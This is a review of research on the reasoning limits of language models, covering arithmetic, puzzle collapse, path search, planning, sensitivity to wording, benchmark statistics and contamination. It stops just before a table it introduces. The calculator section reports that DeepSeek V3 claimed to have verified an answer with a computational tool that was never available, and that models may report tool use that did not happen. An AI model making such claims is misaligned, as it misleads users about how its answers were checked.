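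The researchers measured how far repeated attempts help with arithmetic, though they did not test this formula directly. Eight open reasoning models added and multiplied numbers of up to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. In base 10, every model solved every addition at least once. In base 7, where a column carries at 7 instead of 10, an average of 40% of the multiplications remained unsolved. For six-digit multiplication in base 7, a version of R1 with 14 billion parameters got 14% right at the first attempt and 84% right at least once in 32. A version with 1.5 billion parameters never got a product of seven or more digits right.

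Those extra successes are useful only if there is a way to pick the right answer out of the 32 attempts. Liu and colleagues warn that voting can't always do this, because many attempts may share the same error.

### Calculators and code

Ordinary software can do the arithmetic instead. In the addition tests of *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors without code execution, but with it was the only system whose accuracy did not drop as the numbers grew.

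A model with access to a calculator may not use it. Sato points out that a model may do small multiplications itself because they seem too easy to need a tool, or skip tool calls in a long solution to save space. It can also misuse the result a tool returns. A response may even report tool use that never happened. In the test by sanand0, DeepSeek V3 had no tool available, but its response included a claim to have checked the answer with a "reliable computational tool".

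Mohsenvand's Sketchpad system does exact arithmetic inside the network. A program lays out the numbers on a grid, as on paper, and shows three cells at a time to a specially trained version of Qwen3.5 0.8B. The model returns a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. It passed a test on all 2,446 possible views of three cells. Since each step depends only on its view, this guarantees correct steps for numbers of any length, as long as the program moving the view works properly. Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in the comparison, while its base model solved at most 23. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee when the model can read its earlier steps, as it does in a chain of thought.

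Another of Mohsenvand's theorems shows that if every calculation in a solution is exact and computes the intended function, the final answer can be wrong only if the solver passes the wrong numbers to a calculation or combines the results wrongly. Sketchpad guards against these errors in algebra by checking answers, for example by substituting a solution back into the equation. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, these checks caught all 200 wrong solutions.

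Neither this kind of check nor a calculator can show whether the equation matches the original problem. The check would not have helped PaLM with the wire-cutting question, because the model multiplied correctly but had set up the wrong calculation.

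## Search and deduction as problems grow

In long multiplication, the method determines every step, and the difficulty is carrying them out. A proof or puzzle often allows several possible next steps, only some of which lead to the goal. A model then also has to choose among them, and it can choose a bad one even if it carries that step out correctly.

### Choosing a step and carrying it out

Suppose a model knows that A is true, has to prove F, and may use these rules:

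- If A, then B.
- If A, then C.
- If B, then D.
- If C, then E.
- If E, then F.

Carrying out a step means applying a rule correctly, such as concluding B from A. That inference is valid but doesn't help the model reach F, because B leads only to D, and no rule continues from D. The model should instead conclude C from A, then E, then F. It can't choose between B and C by looking only at the two rules about A, so it has to look further ahead.

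Saparov and colleagues introduced lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to tell which next step leads to the goal. Each round follows every available rule one step further. In the example, round 1 reaches B and C, round 2 reaches D and E, and round 3 reaches F, so the lookahead is 3.

The search can stop early if only one option remains. Without the rule "If B, then D", round 2 would show that B is a dead end. C would then have to be right, and the lookahead would be 2, no matter how many rules separated C from F. In a chain with no branches, the lookahead is always 1.

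### Apple's four puzzles

Researchers at Apple tested models on puzzles that they could make larger in small steps. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, first released in June of that year and later revised, used four:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves |
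| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, only moving forward | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given arrangement | Depends on the arrangement |

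"The Illusion of Thinking" compared standard and reasoning versions of similar models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning turned off and on, and DeepSeek-V3 with R1. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move.

On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero for both, and extra attempts didn't help. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, which take 127 and 255 moves. It collapsed at four checkers of each colour in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and at three pairs in River Crossing.

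The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly began to write less, although most were far below their token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Claude's written reasoning showed that on easy puzzles it often found the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles it found the right solution late, and on the hardest it never found one.

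Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers found this surprising, since following a known method should take much less work than finding one.

The number of moves alone did not explain Claude's errors. In the Tower of Hanoi, it made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve its first error came before move 50, although the method is the same. It almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. A simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas in River Crossing the model has to choose who gets into the boat and check that everyone is safe, so even a short solution can be hard to find.

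### The objections and the replies

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued that the design of the experiments caused the collapse. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

One objection is that some answers are too long for the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while one for 13 disks takes about 82,000 and doesn't. Failures above 12 disks therefore aren't evidence of a failure of reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from the revised paper. But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, well within the limit. The first version of Lawsen's comment had put the largest size that fits at six or seven disks, because it assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen dropped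 this assumption after readers pointed out that models don't.

The revised comment suggests instead that models stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes one that broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". This could explain some incomplete answers, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. They also ran R1 without the usual randomness in choosing tokens, and it still collapsed. With eight disks, it solved fewer than the 18.2% of puzzles it had solved with randomness. The length limit therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but not where the collapse began.

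The objection about River Crossing is correct. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. The revised version leaves them out, on the grounds that the larger boat they need changes the puzzle. The collapse at three pairs remains, and that case is solvable.

Lawsen also points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. A simple method easily finds a good solution, but finding the shortest can require an enormous search. The models may therefore have attempted a harder task than the one the researchers graded.

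Finally, Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, rather than list the moves. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. This is good evidence that the models know the method, but they may have recalled it rather than worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook example. Writing the program also doesn't test whether they can carry out the moves themselves. Shojaee and colleagues answer that allowing tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure.

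Lawrence Chan of METR argues that a model with a code interpreter is the more relevant system to judge. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he also gives a different explanation for the shrinking reasoning. He calls it a sign of good judgement, because the models recognise that writing out thousands of moves invites errors and look for an alternative. That is plausible for a Tower of Hanoi with many disks, but it can't explain failures on puzzles that take 11 or 24 moves. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan adds that the study follows a lot of earlier work on the limits of language models, and a lot disputing that such limits matter in practice.

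Lawsen later said that the comment was a joke. According to The Decoder, he described it as full of errors and was surprised so many people took it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he intended "obvious satire" and then realised "I'd messed up". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used this to dismiss the rebuttal and argued that the original finding still stood. The River Crossing objection is still correct, because it rests on an established mathematical result, but the original argument about token limits failed because of its own assumption.

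### Why accuracy can collapse without a failure to choose

The Tower of Hanoi results suggest that models have the right method but can't apply it reliably for enough steps. Raju and Netrapalli tested this in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026) by giving models a rule for which disk to move. The rule is to write the move's number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models had to write the first c moves for ten disks. The researchers shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help.

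Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all still collapsed as c grew. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention that accumulate over a long text. Once the total error passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. They derive the following formula for the accuracy a:

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^{2}}\right)$$

Here r is the level of noise, q is roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong, and Γ and γ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to

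$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

The table below compares this, for r = 0.0001, with a constant step accuracy chosen to give the same result at 100 moves.

| Moves | Constant step accuracy (99.54%) | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When noise accumulates, accuracy stays almost perfect at first and then falls steeply, so it can collapse abruptly even if the model uses the same correct method throughout. The drop looks even steeper on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

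Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted most of the results well. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition but worked once the prompt prescribed a method, so the model may otherwise switch methods as numbers get longer. The good fit is only modest evidence for the proposed cause, because the formula has two adjustable parameters and a version in which noise accumulates more slowly fits about as well. Another experiment gives the explanation some direct support. When prompted to label each digit with its place value, which should make the right digit easier to find, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

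GPT-4.1 mini made over a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error, using a separate call for each move and voting, which also suggests that the length of the solution is the main obstacle in this puzzle. *LEAD* has models write both each move and the position it produces, so that errors in choosing a move can be separated from errors in working out the resulting position.

### Finding a path through stated links

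A better test of search needs problems that require real choices but don't have enormously long solutions. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, built one from networks of one-way links. The prompt lists each link in the form (5, 3), meaning 5 leads to 3, and the model must find a path from one given point to another.

Reasoning models scored close to the maximum on the hard part of NLGraph, an older benchmark of this kind. OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and R1 96%, compared with 79% for DeepSeek-V3 and 75% for GPT-4o. But the networks in NLGraph are densely linked, so the paths are short. Rameshkumar and colleagues calculated an average lookahead of at most about 1.8.

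Their own dataset, DeepRD, has 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches at the starting point. It also includes chains without branches. The researchers turned the same networks into proof problems by replacing each link with a rule such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf". The invented words prevent a model from relying on world knowledge. The model had to give only the next step of each proof.

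| Task | What the model had to give | Lookahead at which reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Paths in networks | The whole path | About 100 to 200 |
| Proof planning | The next step | About 16 to 32 |

Standard models collapsed earlier, and adding branches made the collapse come sooner. The full o3 model, which the researchers could afford to test on only a few problems, found 10% of the paths at lookaheads of 300 and 512 with two branches, and none with more. In proof planning, accuracy levelled off near the rate expected from random guessing, about 50% with two branches and 25% with four.

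Token limits don't explain the collapse, because the reasoning models rarely reached them and, as in the Apple study, wrote less on the hardest problems. Rameshkumar and colleagues attribute the collapse to the models' reasoning. Their results with chains suggest, more specifically, that the models had trouble finding the next link in a long, shuffled list. Accuracy fell quickly as chains got longer, even though a chain requires no choice. When the prompt listed the links in path order, all the models were almost perfect.

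Larger lookaheads make this list longer. For a lookahead of 100, the right path and at least one competing path must each be about 100 links long, so the prompt contains about 200 links. The proof problems take up more text than the network problems, which may help explain why models collapsed on them sooner. So the test doesn't fully separate difficulty choosing a path from difficulty finding information.

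R1's written reasoning shows the same problem. The researchers read 40 failed attempts at lookaheads of 300 or more. R1 answered "no path" in half of them and gave a wrong path in the other half.

| Error in R1's reasoning | "No path" answers (20) | Wrong paths (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a necessary link partway through | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked a branch at the starting point | 5 | 3 |
| Invented a link | 2 | 16 |

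An attempt can contain more than one error. Overlooking a stated link was the most common error overall. After missing a single link, R1 usually discarded the right branch, followed the wrong one correctly to its end, and concluded that no path existed. When R1 gave a wrong path, it had often overlooked one link and invented another, which let it reach the goal along a route that didn't exist.

To see how common such difficult cases are, Rameshkumar and colleagues measured lookahead in large real networks, including Wikidata facts, scientific citations and biological interactions. Most pairs of points fell well within the range where reasoning models succeed. A lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile in the Wikidata network and in a combined set of 24 others.

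Mathematical proofs were a less favourable case. In NaturalProofs, a collection of real proofs, half were at least 16 lines long and a quarter at least 32. The researchers used the number of lines as a proxy for lookahead, which would put many of these proofs in the range where proof planning collapsed. The proxy is rough, because a long proof may have an obvious next step at every point, and a short one may depend on a single step that is very hard to find.

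The researchers also took a sample of these proofs, changed one line in each, for example by reversing an inequality, and asked models to find the error. Accuracy dropped sharply for longer proofs. The models also reported errors in some unaltered proofs, partly because the dataset is noisy, so the exact figures are unreliable.

The newest model in these tests was o3, from April 2025, so the results don't show whether 2026 models still fail at the same thresholds.

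### Constraint puzzles and newer models

In a constraint puzzle, an early choice may look fine until it conflicts with a much later one. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Suppose the conditions are "x₁ is true or x₂ is false" and "x₂ is true or x₃ is true". Making only x₁ true satisfies the first condition but not the second, while making x₁ and x₃ true satisfies both. Each extra variable doubles the number of possible assignments, and a model has to track all the conditions at once.

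Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, included SAT among nine kinds of puzzle, three of them also in the Apple study. They tested six reasoning models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had used, to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty, and a program checked the answers. These are the results for seven of the puzzles:

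| Puzzle | Easier levels | Harder levels |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All models solved levels 1 and 2 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 |
| Checker Jumping | Several models collapsed at level 2 | Collapse was widespread by levels 5 and 6; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| River Crossing | Most models had trouble from level 2 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained reliable |
| SAT | All models solved levels 1 and 2 | GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6 |
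| Graph colouring (neighbouring points need different colours) | Models did well up to level 3 | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro did best at levels 4 and 5 |
| Water jugs (measure an exact amount with two jugs) | All models solved levels 1 to 3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | All models solved levels 1 to 3 | Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |

The strongest models now collapse only on harder puzzles, if at all. In River Crossing and SAT, the best models showed no collapse within the levels tested. In the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, they still collapsed, but at harder levels than earlier models did. No model led on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro, for example, did best at SAT but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4.

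The study can't show how much of the remaining failure comes from poor choices. It counts incomplete answers and answers the checking program can't read as collapses, so its collapses include problems of length and format as well as faulty reasoning. Utsho and colleagues also take abrupt drops in accuracy as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns instead of following an algorithm. But under Raju and Netrapalli's formula, accuracy can also drop abruptly when a model follows a correct algorithm and small errors accumulate.

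### Planning

Planning tasks require both search and keeping track of a changing situation. Each task describes the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions, including what each action requires and changes. For example, a package must be loaded onto a truck before the truck can deliver it. Early language models often failed at simple planning tasks such as Blocks World.

Recent models plan far better than earlier ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks based on the latest International Planning Competition and checked each plan with a validation program. It also ran classical planners, which are programs built to search for such plans. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, while GPT-5 did about as well as the planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, solved 245, compared with 234 for the best planner.

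The models may get some help from the meaning of words such as "truck" and "package". Their performance fell when Corrêa replaced all the meaningful names, but Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best planners, so familiar wording can't account for most of its success. On the original tasks, Gemini left 115 unsolved and the best planner left 126, so planners also fail at some of these tasks.

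## Dependence on familiar problems and wording

Gemini 3.1 Pro planned less well when Corrêa replaced meaningful names such as "truck" and "package", even though the tasks stayed logically the same. In many experiments of this kind, researchers change details that shouldn't affect a problem's difficulty, such as its names or wording, and check whether accuracy changes. If it does, the model probably relies in part on how closely the problem resembles its training text.

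### Likely text and correct text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted such effects from the way developers train language models. Training rewards a model for predicting how text continues, and common text is more often the right prediction than rare text. Bayes' rule shows how this can interfere with a task that has only one right answer:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) = \frac{P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})}{P(\text{input})}$$

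The first factor in the numerator measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. If the model's estimates were perfect, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, however common its text. Because the estimates are imperfect, wrong answers keep some probability. Suppose a coded message fits the right sentence 90 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 1,000 times as common. The wrong sentence is then about 11 times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

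One test of the prediction used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. Yet with a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site but only 13% of sentences with unlikely words in a jumbled order. In one case, it turned the unusual name "Annathon" into "Annabeth".

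GPT-4 also did much better on common tasks than on rare ones of similar difficulty:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |

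Examples of the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit are common online. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages whose letters had been shifted 1, 3 or 13 places along the alphabet, the three most common shifts in a large sample of web text, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. The difference in accuracy nearly disappeared when two versions of a task were about equally common. For example, GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

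Tokenization is unlikely to explain the results, since GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a set of single-token words. But GPT-4 wasn't prompted to write out its steps, so the scores don't show the best it could do.

### Reasoning models on rare tasks

A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of o1. The model did about as well on the rare versions of the tasks as on the common ones. For example, it joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time. Differences reappeared on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order.

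The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the gap between likely and unlikely sentences was no smaller. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why probability still affects accuracy. Each token in a chain of thought is itself a prediction, so likely text has an advantage there too. And if the model compares several possible answers, it may judge the more familiar one more plausible.

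Later reasoning models can also depend on familiar symbols. In *A2RBench* (2026), replacing the symbols in abstract puzzles with different ones lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.7 for GPT-5.

### Matching fragments of earlier calculations

A model might also solve an unfamiliar problem by piecing together parts of familiar ones. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of this in multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They represented each calculation as a computation graph, in which each value is a point with arrows from the earlier values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph contains 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the digit 3 and a carry of 6. It also contains 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 6 = 34, and finally 343. The length of the longest chain of arrows is the number of steps that must happen in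 sequence.

GPT-3.5 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers grew. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the sizes included in training but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples contained written steps. Training for 60 passes through the data did not help.

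For each new problem, Dziri and colleagues checked how often pieces of its graph had appeared in the training data. A piece was one value and every calculation leading to it. The piece ending in 34, for instance, includes both digit products and the carry. Pieces of problems the model got right had appeared more often in training than pieces of problems it got wrong. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size left out of training, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. They concluded that models match familiar fragments instead of learning a general method.

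The link with training data is only a correlation, and it may arise because common fragments are also easier to compute. Correct answers that follow errors in the working are stronger evidence, since a model that relied on its written steps would rarely reach the right answer after making a mistake in them.

Marcus (2023) argued in *Math is hard* that language models generalise by similarity to their training examples and never learn an algorithm for multiplication. He based this on results from MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right but did worse as the numbers grew.

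This claim about what language models can do is out of date. In Mohsenvand's tests, the leading models of 2026 made no errors on products of two 20-digit numbers. There are nearly 10^40 such pairs, so the models can't have memorised more than a tiny share of the products. They may well have memorised the single-digit products, as people do, but they must be able to combine them in ways they haven't seen.

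### School problems with new names and numbers

The best-known test of this kind for word problems is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. The paper also made harder versions by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. A second added clause takes 25% off bills over $10, which changes the answer to $18.

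A further version, GSM-NoOp, adds a remark that does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

These are the scores of five of the 25 models, all with written steps:

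| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

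Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The results for added clauses are weak evidence for this, because the clauses make the questions harder and require more calculations. The accuracy of o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the test, barely fell when clauses were added.

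### The statistical criticisms

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* objected to the treatment of chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that a model's score varied among the 50 sets of 100 questions. But some variation is inevitable if a model sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. If it has a chance p of answering each of N questions correctly, and the answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score is

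$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For GPT-4o, with p = 0.949 and N = 100, this gives 2.2 percentage points, compared with a measured 1.9. For Gemma 2 9B, it gives 4.1 points, compared with a measured 3.0. The scores varied slightly less than the formula predicts. The formula also explains why scores varied more on harder questions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had taken as a sign of pattern matching. The standard deviation is largest when p is 0.5, so it rises as a high score falls towards 50%.

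The same analysis compared each model's scores on the original and new questions. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was not statistically significant. Three did significantly worse on the new questions and one did better. Taken together, the models showed a weak tendency to do worse.

The new questions may also have been harder. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, ICLR Blogposts estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower the chance of correct arithmetic by 4.5 points, from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's accuracy across all the templates fell only slightly more, by 5.9 points.

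In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models, accounting for how versions of the same question are related. Eight models showed a significant change. The new questions did contain larger numbers overall, and adjusting for this made the change insignificant in four of the eight. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

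In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument. The criticisms show that small drops like these are poor evidence about whether models can reason. They don't prove that the models were unaffected, because a test with only 100 original questions could easily miss a real drop of a few points.

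### Irrelevant remarks in newer tests

The criticisms do not apply to the finding about irrelevant remarks. ICLR Blogposts confirmed that every model did significantly worse when the questions included them. Adding eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, all without the remark, did not generally restore accuracy. Reasoning models were affected too. In one problem, o1-preview had to work out what someone should pay now, and the question included the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

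But some of the remarks may not be clearly irrelevant. A reader might reasonably wonder why a question mentions five small kiwis if they don't affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the test on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with remarks, so Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. Accuracy dropped by about as much as in the original study.

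GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark could affect the answer, and accepted only 117 as irrelevant. One of the accepted remarks mentioned a discount on purchases larger than the one in the question. On the 117 questions, the drop was 0 to 2 points and not statistically significant. Opus, as a second judge, kept 36% of the remarks, and the drop was still not significant.

This shows that current models can ignore a remark when it is clearly irrelevant. It is weaker evidence that the original errors were reasonable. The filter removed a remark that bags "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season, although a careful reader would see that last season's weight doesn't matter. Remarks that confuse one language model are probably more likely to seem ambiguous to another, so the filter may have removed the questions that models get wrong.

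*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) separates the effect of extra text from the effect of extra numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both misleading remarks and neutral filler sentences. With written steps, filler that contained digits lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and the misleading remarks lowered it by about twice as much. Filler without digits had no measurable effect, so the added length did not cause the drop. Models seem to use some numbers just because they appear in the text.

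Reasoning doesn't always help a model ignore irrelevant material. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested models that use software tools, giving them some information that was unreliable or irrelevant. In most settings, reasoning models were less robust than non-reasoning models. They often failed to filter out the irrelevant information and sometimes invented explanations that made it seem to fit.

### Facts in reverse and premises out of order

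The order of information can matter as much as its wording. A model that has learned "A is B" from its training text may be unable to answer a question that requires "B is A", a failure that Berglund and colleagues first reported in 2023 and called the reversal curse. In one experiment, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name her son. The failure affects facts learned during training, and models can usually reverse a statement that appears in the prompt.

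The February 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman) reports that researchers attribute the reversal curse to training that always predicts later words from earlier ones. Text that mentions Cruise before his mother trains the model to produce her name from his, but not his from hers. BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, did not have the problem. Adding reversed versions of facts to the training data reduces it.

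The survey still calls the reversal curse a fundamental failure, but the studies it cites date from 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models may be able to get around it by listing possible answers and checking each in the direction they learned, but only if the list includes the right one. Models also have trouble recalling a fact partway through a two-hop question, so learning a fact in one form still doesn't guarantee that they can use it in another.

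The order of premises doesn't affect what can be deduced from them. "If A, then B" and "If B, then C" imply "If A, then C" whichever comes first. But in 2024, Xinyun Chen and colleagues at Google found that changing the order could lower models' accuracy by more than 30%. The models did best when the premises appeared in the order in which a proof would use them. This is probably because the network can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones. If the premises follow the order of the proof, it can begin to combine them as it processes them, rather than having to retrieve them afterwards.

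The effect persisted in at least some reasoning models. In path-finding tests by Rameshkumar and colleagues (2025), models failed on long, shuffled lists of links but were almost perfect when the links appeared in path order. Writing out steps lets a model put premises into a useful order, but the model still has to find each premise. Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much order still affects them.

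### Old findings in a 2026 survey

Song and colleagues also state that language models "quickly fail in arithmetic as operands increase", especially in multiplication. Every paper they cite for failures in basic arithmetic dates from 2023 or 2024. One of them, by Nikankin and colleagues, studied the direct answers that Llama 3 8B and similar models gave to short sums. Such findings still help explain how those models calculate, but they can't show what reasoning models can do with written steps. Mohsenvand's multiplication tests show that the survey's statement no longer holds for the leading models.

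The survey is right about some of the weaknesses it calls current. For example, it describes counting as unreliable, and its evidence for this includes papers from 2025 and covers reasoning models. But because surveys rely on earlier papers, one published in 2026 can mainly describe models from two or three years before. A general statement about what language models can't do is therefore hard to judge without knowing which models researchers tested and whether those models could write out their reasoning.

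### Contamination and fresh problems

Familiarity can also make a model look better than it is. Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains questions from the test. Suppose a model can solve 70% of new problems and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of a test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. If researchers change the numbers in the questions so that the memorised answers no longer help, its score will fall to 70%, although its ability hasn't changed.

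GSM8K has been public since 2021, and Mirzadeh and colleagues gave contamination as one explanation for the lower scores on their new questions. Contamination is hard to check directly because developers rarely disclose how much their training data overlaps with tests. Researchers therefore use problems that a model can't have seen. They can fill templates with new values, keep a test private, or use problems published after the model's training data was collected. Wen and colleagues used the last method when they tested a model on AIME 2025.

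A comparison between old and new problems is fair only if both sets are equally hard. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, for example, lower scores even if a model has memorised nothing. GSM1K, a set of new questions from 2024, partly avoids this problem by matching the style and difficulty of GSM8K.

New test problems can also become familiar to models after publication. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so developers can now train models on any number of similar questions. The team did not publish the questions with irrelevant remarks, which protects those questions from contamination but also kept other researchers from checking whether the remarks were truly irrelevant.

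## Whether the written steps do the work

If familiarity helps a model reach an answer, its written steps may not have produced that answer. This raises three separate questions: whether the answer depends on the written steps, whether the steps describe what the network computed, and whether the model detects a wrong step. For example, a model could rely on every step and still never detect a mistake in one.

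### Faults inserted into the steps

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a step by changing the step. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models GSM8K questions with the beginning of a solution and had them finish it. They compared correct beginnings with faulty ones, using 100 questions for each of five kinds of fault. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the models.

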